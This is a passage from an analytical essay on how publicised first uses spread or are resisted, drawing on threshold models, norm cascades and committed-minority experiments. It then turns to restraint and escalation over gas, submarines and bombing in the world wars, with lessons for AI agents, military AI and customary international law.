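In an invented example of how publicity could matter, ten firms are deciding whether to let an AI agent spend customers' money without asking each time. Each firm has a threshold, which is the number of other firms it must see acting before it will act. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The firm with a threshold of 0 goes ahead, but the other nine each need to see at least two firms acting, so the process stops.

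Now suppose that publicity makes this one act look like two, perhaps because the firm and its supplier each announce it and readers take the announcements for separate events. The two firms with a threshold of 2 then act, so three firms are now acting. The mistake has to last only until those two firms have committed themselves. After that, three real cases are enough for the firm with a threshold of 3, four are enough for the next, and so on until all ten firms act.

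A casual reader could make this kind of mistake about Mastercard's national firsts by counting one network's repeated practice as a dozen separate developments. But the example of the firms works only because their thresholds rise with almost no gaps. If the two firms with a threshold of 2 had needed to see three others, the same publicity would have had no effect. If the firm with a threshold of 5 had needed to see six, the process would have stopped at five firms, assuming they were counting correctly by then.

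Granovetter's simulations suggest that complete cascades are fragile. He and his co-workers took the original crowd, in which all 100 people riot, and assumed that people were influenced more by friends than by strangers. In most of the settings they tried, the most common result was a single rioter.

Friendships can also lead an undecided person to act. Suppose someone has a threshold of 50%, and 48 of the 100 people in a crowd are rioting. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice. The rioters now seem to number 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Firms probably weigh each other similarly, so a bank may be influenced more by what one rival bank does than by what several pizza chains do.

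Only acts that people know about count towards a threshold. Granovetter points out that many people may be ready to adopt a new practice but hold back because those who have already adopted it keep quiet.

The model is also limited because a threshold describes what someone will do, which may differ from what they think is right. Granovetter cites interviews by the sociologist David Matza with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to commit crimes or particularly want to. They joined in because they would have lost status by holding back once others had started. Firms that copy a competitor's use of AI for fear of falling behind may be in the same position. A practice can therefore spread through a whole industry while most people in it still think it improper.

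People can also act alike without a cascade, because each is responding to the same event. When it starts to rain, people on a street open their umbrellas at about the same time, whatever their neighbours do. Firms that adopt AI agents in the same month may likewise be responding to a cheaper model or a new payment system.

Some actors also have two limits, one for joining and one for leaving. A cautious person might join a riot at 50% participation but leave at 90%, fearing that so large a riot would bring reprisals. A firm might follow a few competitors, then withdraw when the practice becomes common enough to attract a regulator. The simple model excludes such actors, and when they are included, the number taking part may never settle.

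### How norms spread among states

The threshold model takes people's preferences as given. Finnemore and Sikkink study how governments come to accept a new standard, and divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. These are people or groups who work to create or change a norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was deeply affected by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the rule that armies should treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral.

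If enough governments adopt a norm, it then spreads rapidly, in what is called a norm cascade. Governments that have adopted it pressure the rest with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. The others adopt it too because they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. For example, few people now debate whether women should vote.

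Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the tipping point between the first two stages rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. For women's suffrage, they start counting in 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls women's rights convention in the United States. By 1930, twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of those that existed at the time. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The pace rose from about one state every four years to more than two a year.

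The reasons for adoption also changed. Before 1930, every country that introduced women's suffrage did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries introduced it without that pressure. The speed of adoption is weaker evidence of a cascade, because some of the later adopters may have been new states writing their first election laws.

The campaign against anti-personnel land mines moved much faster. By May 1997 about 60 states, again roughly a third, supported a ban. That December, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 states backed the Ottawa treaty against the mines. They add that some states matter more than others. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may have been especially influential. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

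The one-third figure is a rough summary of past cases, and researchers placed the tipping point in each case by looking back at when adoption sped up. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when or where it will happen. Many norms never tip. Some of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also organised a powerful campaign against alcohol, which failed to reach a tipping point. Under the threshold model, norms may have tipped at about a third of states because that many adopters happened to meet the thresholds of many other governments, but testing this would require knowing those thresholds.

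These cases also differ from most publicised firsts in what people were trying to achieve. Campaigners for suffrage and against land mines spent years persuading governments to accept a new obligation. A first use of AI usually loosens an existing rule, or happens where no clear rule exists, and the user doesn't need to persuade anyone beforehand.

The closest parallel in Finnemore and Sikkink's account is the deliberately improper act. Suffragettes broke windows and chained themselves to fences to draw attention to a demand, not to make window-breaking acceptable. A company that announces the first purchase by an AI agent, by contrast, wants the act itself to become normal. The one-third estimate is little help in judging how many such purchases that would take.

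### How large a minority has to be

Experimenters can vary the number of people who support a change, which historians cannot do with a past campaign. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each player earned ten cents if the two names matched and lost ten cents if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name.

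Then the experimenters' confederates, whom the other players could not identify, all began typing a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the final round an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name. In each of the other five groups, they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

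Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In the computer model they used to predict it, the necessary minority is a little over 10% when people remember their last four encounters and about 40% when they remember their last hundred. If people like the new convention twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10% is enough.

Other estimates of the share of people needed to change a social norm range from 3.5% to 40%, according to the review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). Iacopini, Petri and colleagues found in a model that even a very small minority can succeed if people rarely change their views (*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, 2021).

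*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) tested whether a committed minority could change a convention among language models. After groups of models settled on a shared name, the researchers added members that always used another one. It took a larger minority to overturn a name that the models tended to favour. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct models abandoned the less favoured name without any committed members. The size of the minority needed therefore depends partly on which convention it is trying to replace.

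The experiment with human players is weak evidence about a single act, such as a first use, because the confederates kept entering the new name until the game ended. A player who entered an odd name in only one round would probably have had no effect on the group. Publicity might make up for the lack of repetition, because a single story can reach many people, but the experiment did not test this.

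The players also had no reason to think either name wrong, and they earned money by agreeing. Someone who believes software should never decide whom to shoot has a reason to resist that doesn't depend on what others do. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment to an established practice could make it harder to change.

### Views that people already hold

An act can also spread because many people already wanted to do the same but were afraid to be seen doing it. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's opinions because one expects disapproval. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) summarises his argument that many people in the Soviet Union in the late 1980s opposed the communist regime but believed that others supported it. If the government had held a referendum, they would quickly have discovered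 how many people agreed with them.

People can make this mistake in free countries too. According to research that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, most white Americans in 1968 greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a situation in which most people privately reject a view, wrongly think that most others accept it, and behave accordingly.

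The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, from whom Finnemore and Sikkink take the term "norm cascade", applies similar reasoning to social norms in general. People may follow a norm they dislike because the first person to break it faces severe consequences. Each person who breaks it openly reduces the consequences for the next, so a norm that looked secure can collapse quickly.

On this account, a publicised first use can have an effect without persuading anybody. Programmers who privately think their colleagues are too cautious about AI agents may start saying so after reading that a respected company lets agents work unsupervised. The effect depends on how many such people there are. If most people are quietly uneasy about AI agents, the same news could instead lead them to voice their unease.

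Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether news about other people's views could lead people to voice opinions they had held back. In the 2016 US presidential election, Donald Trump won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area, while Hillary Clinton won the county that contains the city. In 2018 the researchers truthfully told half of 1,600 people from the area that Trump had won the metropolitan area, and the other half that Clinton had won the county.

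The researchers then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation to an organisation that campaigns to reduce immigration. The donation cost the participant nothing. The researchers promised half the participants anonymity and led the others to expect that people from their area could see their individual decisions.

| What participants read | Authorised the donation in private | Authorised it when expecting to be seen |
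|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The information made no measurable difference to what people did in private. Some of those who read about Clinton's victory, though, were evidently willing to give up a dollar to avoid being seen supporting the organisation. This reluctance disappeared among those who read about Trump's victory. On average, they also estimated that 50.1% of local voters would agree with an anti-immigration statement, compared with 42.6% in the Clinton group. Participants made these estimates after deciding about the donation, so some may have adjusted them to justify their decision.

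In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues studied how people judge someone who expresses such a view. They asked 1,830 self-identified Democrats to divide two dollars between themselves and a person who had authorised the donation. On average, the Democrats gave 88 cents when that person had acted publicly in an area where they believed Trump had won. They gave 78 to 81 cents when the person had acted privately or in an area where they believed Clinton had won. The share who gave nothing was 8% in the first case and 18% to 22% in the others.

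The researchers' explanation is that the Democrats suspected the donor of going along with the neighbours, so they were less sure the donor really held the view. This matches the second half of Sunstein's argument, that the penalty for breaking a norm shrinks as more people seem to break it.

An election is unusually good evidence of what other people think, because it counts many private choices. The first payment by an AI agent reflects the decisions of a few companies and perhaps one customer. People can learn from it that a bank was willing to allow such a payment, but they can learn much less about whether other customers approve.

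### A court ruling and the reaction to it

A court ruling is more like a first use, because a few people decide and everyone else hears about it. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples have a right to marry. They surveyed 1,063 people five times, from March to late July, about four weeks after the ruling.

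Right after the ruling, participants' estimates of how much other Americans supported same-sex marriage rose sharply, among liberals and conservatives alike. The injunctive norm had changed without a shift in the participants' own opinions, as the research team later recounted in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*

Tankard and Paluck also ran a controlled experiment, leading some participants to expect a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage and others to expect one against it. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought public support was higher, and their personal attitudes also became more favourable. The finding that attitudes stayed the same comes from their study of the real ruling, which covered only a few weeks.

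Attitudes may also follow, but more slowly. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own marriage laws. Those states may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be.

The 2015 study left unclear whether people had responded to the ruling or to the celebrations that followed, when the White House was lit in rainbow colours and wedding pictures filled social media. A later ruling helped to separate the two. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and large protests followed. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues interviewed people before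 a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the official decision.

People's own opinions on abortion again showed no direct effect. But this time their beliefs about others moved away from the ruling, as they came to think more Americans supported abortion rights. Clark and colleagues argue that extensive news coverage of the opposition contributed to this. According to Behavioral Scientist, the change after the leak was about half the size of the change after the marriage ruling.

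If people respond to first uses of AI in the same way, the reported reaction may matter more than the act. An army that captures soldiers with robots may hope to make the practice look normal. But if the coverage is mostly alarmed comments, readers may conclude that most people object, and the norm against the practice could strengthen.

### What decides whether one act matters

In the threshold model, one more act prompts someone else to act only if that person was waiting for exactly that many others to go first. In Kuran's and Sunstein's accounts, an act matters if it corrects or distorts people's beliefs about what others want. Both effects are possible after a publicised first use, and each could set off the other, because people who copy the act give others new evidence about what is acceptable.

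None of these studies shows a single act by an ordinary firm or army having such an effect. The successful confederates made up at least a quarter of their group and never gave up. The Supreme Court has an authority that a payments company lacks, and its marriage ruling changed the law for the whole country. The election result reflected the choices of many voters. The studies make it plausible that a publicised first use could change behaviour, but also give reasons to expect that most will not.

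To predict the effect of a particular first, a researcher would need to know how many actors have low thresholds, whether there is a gap just above the first threshold, how many earlier cases people believe have occurred, and whose behaviour they pay attention to. The researcher would also have to measure hidden approval and disapproval separately from what people say in public. An ordinary survey about AI does not provide most of this, because someone who calls a practice acceptable may still wait for five competitors to try it.

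Granovetter accepts that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, but a researcher can estimate them afterwards from the order in which people adopted a practice. David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages began using family planning between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds varied with the women's characteristics, then predicted what had happened in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of standard methods when the characteristics accounted for more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they accounted for less. Granovetter urges caution because nobody could have measured some of these characteristics before the period began, and because their close correlation with the thresholds did not explain them.

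Researchers could try to estimate thresholds for AI agents in the same way, since banks and card networks keep dated records of who adopted what. But the estimates might not apply to a new use, because in Granovetter's model a threshold is specific to a situation. A bank that lets agents buy cinema tickets after two rivals have done so may wait for twenty before letting them take out loans.

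## Copied or condemned: submarines, bombing and poison gas from 1914 to 1945

Like banks, armies and navies can copy, condemn or ignore a rival's new practice. In the two world wars they did all three with poison gas, submarines and bombers. By 1945 navies routinely sank merchant ships without warning and air forces routinely bombed cities, although governments had promised to do neither. But Britain and Germany fought for more than five years in the Second World War without using gas against each other, despite each having tens of thousands of tons of it.

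*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a think-tank study from the Center for a New American Security, compares these cases with many other attempts to limit weapons, from the medieval crossbow to the land mine, to find out which limits might work for AI.

### The gas attack at Ypres

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, European governments agreed to ban projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. The attack that made gas notorious, almost nine months into the First World War, was the first publicised use but not the first known one. In August 1914 French soldiers threw tear gas grenades, which French police had earlier used to catch a gang of bank robbers, but the gas drifted away in the open air. That October Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the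 Russians, but the tear gas turned to liquid in the cold.

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. The wind carried it towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops and many Germans. The survivors fled, but the Germans made little use of the gap, partly because they did not want to walk into the gas.

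Britain and France denounced the attack as a violation of international law. Germany replied that the Hague declaration covered only gas in projectiles, and this gas had been released from canisters. That reading of the text was correct, though Germany had already fired gas shells twice. By the test that Finnemore and Sikkink apply to American land mines, Germany's need to justify itself is evidence that it still recognised the rule.

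A few months later, at the Battle of Loos, Britain copied the first use it had denounced. Its soldiers also opened chlorine canisters by hand, relying on the same loophole in the Hague rules, and a breeze blew the gas back over their own lines. To avoid such accidents, both sides switched to shells and mortars, and neither pretended any longer to follow the rules.

Scharre and Lamberth think Germany acted partly because it feared that France would act first. The fear persisted even though the French grenades had failed, and American newspapers may have made it worse by wrongly reporting that France had an artillery shell that released poison gas. If those reports did influence Germany, they helped bring about its first use of the weapon.

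By the end of the war the armies had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas had killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's 17 million dead.

### Merchant ships and cities

The law of the sea let a warship attack an enemy warship without warning, but required it to stop and search a merchant ship and see the crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines could hardly do this because they depended on stealth, were very vulnerable on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew.

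German submarines nevertheless mostly kept to the rules at first. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, which in effect blockaded Germany. Germany retaliated in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where its submarines might sink merchant ships without warning. The United States, still neutral, proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, arguing that Germany's war zone already amounted to "a claim to torpedo on sight".

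Britain had itself done much to blur the line between merchant ships and warships. It had begun arming merchant ships in 1913, and Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, assured Parliament that the guns were only for defence. But the government told crews they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. A German captain who surfaced to give the required warning therefore risked being fired on.

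On 7 May 1915, two weeks after Ypres, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. The American public was outraged, and the US government protested that submarines could not attack commerce without disregarding "fairness, reason, justice, and humanity". After another sinking and another protest, Germany ordered its captains in August not to sink passenger ships without warning. Attacks on merchant ships subsided for the rest of the year and were intermittent in 1916. In January 1917, Germany announced unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain, hoping to break the stalemate, and in April the United States declared war. The outcry over the *Lusitania* had led Germany to show some restraint, but only until it wanted the military advantage badly enough.

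Bombing from the air began even sooner. The Hague conferences had banned dropping projectiles from balloons and, in 1907, attacks on undefended towns by any means. A month into the war a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, missed its target and killed nine civilians. Soon all sides were bombing each other's cities. Londoners called the German airships "baby-killers". Germany's 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people.

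The British also concluded from the raids that bombing did more harm to morale than to physical targets. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) after the war, claimed that the effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one, apparently without any evidence. Although Britain had condemned the raids, the RAF acted on this theory and invested heavily in long-range bombers, preparing to bomb an enemy on a much larger scale.

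### Why governments banned gas but kept the submarine

In 1922 the five main victors of the war signed a treaty covering both submarines and gas. It banned gas as a weapon "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world", but allowed submarines if they followed the old rules about warning merchant ships and protecting crews. The treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the ban on gas, and agreements of 1930 and 1936 repeated the rules for submarines.

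Usefulness explains more of the difference than horror does, since the sinking of the *Lusitania* had horrified people too. Gas killed few troops who had protective gear and did little to decide the war, while submarines had threatened the supplies of Britain, the world's strongest naval power. When Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the conference that led to the 1922 treaty, France and others answered that the problem was how Germany had used them, not the weapon itself. In 1899, many governments had expected submarines to mainly help countries that couldn't afford a large navy. Such countries had little reason to give them up to please Britain, which depended on trade by sea.

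The ban on gas could also build on an aversion to poisoned weapons that appears in Hindu texts more than 2,000 years old. A minority did not share this aversion. General Amos Fries, who ran the US Chemical Warfare Service and so had an interest in its survival, called gas "just as sportsman-like" as machine guns.

Many governments ratified the 1925 protocol on the condition that they would no longer be bound by it if an enemy used gas against them. They had in effect promised only not to use gas first, and one confirmed use by an enemy would have released them.

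### The incidents that tested each limit

By the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany had signed the 1936 rules on submarines, agreed not to bomb undefended civilians, and promised each other not to be the first to use gas. But incidents that no government had wanted soon tested each of these limits. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) asks why some of these incidents ended restraint and others changed nothing.

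His answer is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs and norms about the best way to fight. If a prohibited kind of attack suits the way a service expects to win, its officers will tend to treat an enemy's accident as deliberate, use it as propaganda and stress the advantages of replying in kind. If it doesn't, they will accept that the incident was an accident, play it down and try to reassure the enemy.

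The limit on submarines was the first to break down. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* off Ireland, killing 112 people. Hitler had strictly ordered restraint to keep Britain and America from becoming more hostile. The captain, Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship because it was zigzagging and showing no lights. Neither was true, and the evening was clear. Legro doubts that Lemp sank a passenger liner on purpose, and points to his training. Germany's submarine service taught its captains to be aggressive and to regard merchant shipping as their natural target, and taught them the legal procedures only on the eve of war. Hitler and the head of the navy could not believe that a German submarine was responsible, but Karl Dönitz, who had trained the crews, thought it quite possible.

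Britain declared the sinking intentional and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the 1936 rules. German submarine officers cited those measures when they asked their superiors to lift the restrictions. In a memo that September, the German naval staff suggested silently approving attacks on darkened ships if captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

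British submariners behaved differently. In December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*. Its captain could have torpedoed the liner from underwater, but he surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the law required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was in fact carrying troops and was a lawful target. The Royal Navy revered the battleship, regarded the submarine as a weapon for weaker countries and had not trained its crews to attack trade.

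The limits on bombing lasted longer. On the night of 11 May 1940 the RAF bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and four days later the British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany. According to Legro, Germany did not retaliate. One of Hitler's generals recalled that Hitler once dismissed the raids as a mistake by someone who had lost his head during the battle for France. The German air force, the Luftwaffe, saw its main job as defeating the enemy's air force and helping the army advance, and it had made few preparations for bombing civilians on a large scale.

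On 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot an aircraft factory and oil refineries east of London and bombed the capital instead, killing four people. The raid was too small to look like a deliberate decision to start bombing capital cities, and Hitler was so angry that he sent the crews to the infantry. But the next day Churchill, now prime minister, called for retaliation, and about 100 British bombers set off for Berlin. Hitler responded with months of raids on London, and both sides gave up trying to spare each other's cities.

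Churchill may have been waiting for an excuse to bomb Berlin. He had discussed doing so in July, with 1 September as a planning date. The RAF had urged him since the spring to attack German territory, and its intelligence staff reported effects on German morale, though these reports were probably based more on hope than on evidence. Churchill had doubted such claims before the war, but that July he wrote that without a devastating bomber offensive he did not "see a way through".

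The limit on gas survived several incidents. In December 1943 German aircraft raided the Italian port of Bari and hit an American supply ship, the *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The gas spread through the harbour and over the town. About 1,000 civilians and a number of soldiers died, many from the poisoned air and water. The Allies imposed censorship and told doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms. When the secret began to come out, they drafted a statement repeating that they would not use gas unless the enemy did first.

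The bridge at Jaslo is a better test than Bari, where the gas belonged to the Allies and they could not have blamed Germany without explaining why it was there. Polish troops defending the bridge in September 1939 used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and General Halder stopped the German Foreign Ministry from publicising it. In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The army conceded that one gas bomb might have fallen and took the matter no further.

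British officers were just as keen to keep the use of gas quiet. In 1940, after reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, the War Office decided that if Italy did so, "Publicity should not (repeat not) be given to the fact". At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and his counterpart believed him.

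Neither the German nor the British army liked gas much. German commanders planned to win by moving fast, and gas slowed an advance and clogged supply lines. Many British officers associated it with the interfering civilian chemists of the previous war. The RAF was more open to using gas but would not carry it in place of the explosives and firebombs it preferred.

Officers on both sides seem to have understood the danger of publicity. They helped preserve the rule against gas by keeping quiet about incidents that might have ended it.

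### Culture or calculation?

Legro compares his theory with three others. One attributes accidents to the confusion of battle. Another is that a country will escalate when it fears losing by waiting, and the third is that all armed forces will push for escalation once a war has begun. He applies the four theories to seven situations, including the *Salmon*'s encounter with the *Bremen*. By his count, his cultural theory correctly predicts the outcome in all seven, and none of the others does so in more than three.

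Legro studied only seven situations, and he knew how each had ended when he worked out what each theory would have predicted. Culture is also hard to separate from strategy. The Luftwaffe supported the army partly because Germany's main enemies were on land, and in the summer of 1940 Hitler still hoped for peace with Britain. Legro grants that this explains some of Germany's restraint. But he replies that even after July, when Britain had made clear it would fight on, the Luftwaffe's orders were to defeat the RAF and then assist an invasion, with terror bombing only as retaliation.

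Scharre and Lamberth explain the same events with little reference to culture. In their account, governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Whether a limit then lasts depends on several practical matters, above all whether everyone knows exactly what is forbidden. They argue that in wartime armies hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will do the same to them.

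The military-value explanation fits the history of gas fairly well. By 1939 armies knew from experience that gas would make a war more terrible without doing much to win it. But a weapon's value is a matter of judgement, and the two works disagree about how armies judged gas. Legro finds that all the main participants thought it had significant military uses, and Germany's chemical warfare chief believed that it gave an attacker the advantage of surprise. Each service seems to have seen value in the weapon it already liked. The RAF, for example, kept its faith in bombing long after the results had fallen short of its hopes.

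How horrific a weapon seemed explains less about whether it was copied or condemned. Bombing had been widely condemned, including by a unanimous League of Nations in 1938, before it killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Legro notes that the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flame-throwers, while some considered it illegitimate to gas them there.

Scharre and Lamberth take their point about clear lines from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other. A rule allowing some gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom. The rules for bombing had this problem. They allowed attacks on factories and railway stations, which stood in cities, by aircraft that often could not hit the right part of a city. Each side could therefore move towards bombing civilians in small steps,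 claiming at each step to be answering the other.

Newspapers could make an attack look larger than it was. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,000 people, but Allied papers reported 30,000 dead. Scharre and Lamberth say the attack led Britain to start bombing military targets on German soil. But Britain had raided Mönchengladbach a few days earlier, so Rotterdam cannot explain the whole change in British policy.

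A clear line is also less of a safeguard than Schelling's argument suggests. Scharre and Lamberth believe that either side could easily have noticed a use of gas. Yet the German army judged the evidence insufficient even though twelve of its soldiers had mustard gas wounds. A clear rule helps those who want restraint agree on what to refrain from, but it doesn't make anyone want restraint. The clarity of the rule also doesn't explain why Germany overlooked British bombs in May while Britain seized on German bombs in August, since the same unclear rule applied to both.

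Strong evidence supports fear of reprisal as an explanation for restraint. Germany bombed Poland heavily in 1939, when Poland could do almost nothing in return, while Hitler forbade his forces to start an air war with Britain. Japan used gas in China, which had none. In 1942 the British Army preferred to ignore this, because retaliating might have brought gas attacks on India. But in 1944, when India was no longer in danger, Britain's military chiefs still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas. Fear of reprisal in India can't explain that refusal, so it supports the argument about culture.

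Culture adds the least to the explanation of submarine warfare. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and any ship with a radio could now report a surfaced submarine to the Royal Navy. The old rules would probably have collapsed within months even if Lemp had let the *Athenia* pass. British captains followed them for longer, but also had less to gain by breaking them, because the British surface fleet had already driven much of Germany's trade from the sea.

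The two accounts therefore work best together. Scharre and Lamberth's criteria show which limits were fragile, and Legro's argument helps explain why one incident broke a fragile limit while another passed almost unnoticed.

### When a first use was copied, and whether military AI is similar

Armies copied a first use most readily when they did not know how useful the weapon was and feared falling behind. In 1915 nobody knew whether gas could win the war, so even failed attempts encouraged others to try it. By 1939 armies knew what gas could do and were much less tempted to use it. Military AI is closer to gas in 1915. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, armed forces believe it could change the outcome of wars, though nobody can yet measure the advantage and some of the excitement is probably hype. The fighting in Ukraine has since given armies more evidence, but the robots that took positions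 there were mostly under remote control, so their success is little evidence of the value of letting software choose whom to attack.

Copying also required the means and a service that wanted to use them. The RAF had bombers, and officers who had argued for years that bombing would win wars, so a single stray raid was enough to prompt it to copy. In the threshold model, its threshold was very low. The Luftwaffe had aircraft but little interest in a campaign against civilians, and it did not respond in kind to several British raids.

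The means to use military AI are spreading quickly because much of the technology is civilian, but the will to use it probably varies a good deal. A Ukrainian brigade that attracts recruits with videos of its robots has an obvious reason to welcome more autonomy, while an air force run by pilots may be slower to hand flying over to software. What a country's officers were already training for and spending money on could help predict how it will react to an enemy's first use. This evidence is more useful than motives reconstructed afterwards because it exists before the incident.

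First uses spread further where the rules allowed part of the practice, as with submarines and bombers. AI is an extreme case because it is a general-purpose technology. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" to a promise by nineteenth-century governments not to use industry in war. An army that uses software to schedule repairs can extend it to sorting surveillance images and then to suggesting targets, without any step as obvious as opening a gas canister.

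Governments could draw narrower lines. Those worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run, because an observer can see a drone's size. They could also set rules for how unmanned ships behave near other vessels. Such rules have the simplicity that helped the ban on gas, but they also rule out some weapons that nobody particularly objects to, including drones that a person controls throughout. Armies that already rely on those drones would give up a lot by accepting the rules.

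In all the wartime cases, the two sides could discover what kind of weapon had sunk a ship or burned soldiers, even when they argued about whether the attack was intentional. With AI, that may not be possible. A drone directed by software can look the same as one flown by a person, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed, and the wounds will look the same too. This makes it easier for false reports of a first use to spread, like the American newspaper reports of a French gas shell. It also makes a real first use easier to overlook if the army attacked would rather not respond.

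If an autonomous weapon struck the wrong target, the government under attack would have to decide whether the weapon had malfunctioned or the enemy had deliberately broken a restriction. The twelve bombers over London raised the same question of accident or intent. Legro's cases suggest that the government would choose the explanation that suited its armed forces, unless the enemy could support its account with evidence.

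Of the conditions that produced restraint, fear of reprisal transfers least well to AI. Britain and Germany each expected that if they used gas, the other would use it on their soldiers and cities. An army can't threaten to answer an autonomous attack in kind if it can't tell that the attack was autonomous. Even if it can tell, the threat is weaker, because being targeted by software may be no worse for a soldier than being targeted by a human pilot. A government may fear losing control of the fighting, but that danger is more abstract than a mustard gas attack on London.

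Leaders could also keep gas in guarded stores until they chose to release it, so a junior officer was unlikely to start a gas war. Software alone offers no such assurance, because a state could show inspectors weapons that need a person's approval to fire, then remove that requirement with an update after they left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest monitoring software continuously or building limits into the hardware, but they say governments would still have to develop both methods.

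## Acceptance without objection: satellites, drone strikes and air defence

Officers who kept quiet about stray uses of gas in the Second World War helped preserve the rule against it. Silence can also help create a new rule. If a government does something new publicly and no other government objects, it can later argue that the others accepted it. Lawyers use "acquiescence" for silence that people later treat as acceptance.

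### When silence counts

Governments have to follow both the treaties they sign and customary international law, which grows out of what governments do. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) gives the two elements of customary law as "dense" state practice and a belief that the law requires or allows the practice. Without this belief, a practice is only a habit. For example, governments send condolences when a foreign leader dies, but they don't think the law obliges them to.

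Silence can be evidence of the second element. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, concluded that states' failure to react to a practice over time may show that they accept it as law, provided they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government's silence therefore means little if it had no reason to care about an act or did not know about it, which is why publicity matters to the law.

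Lawyers disagree about how quickly customary international law can form. The UN General Assembly had recently passed unanimous resolutions on outer space when, in 1965, the lawyer Bin Cheng argued that custom could be "instant", because states that clearly agree on what the law is need not wait for years of practice. Critics replied that this drops state practice, one of the two elements of custom, and turns the Assembly's recommendations into legislation. In 1969 the International Court of Justice accepted that custom can form in a short time, but only if practice is extensive and virtually uniform. The International Law Commission later rejected instant custom outright.

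On the prevailing view, a single act cannot make law, however famous it is. It can still begin a body of practice, and people may come to regard something as proper long before lawyers would call it custom.

### Sputnik and the right to fly over other countries

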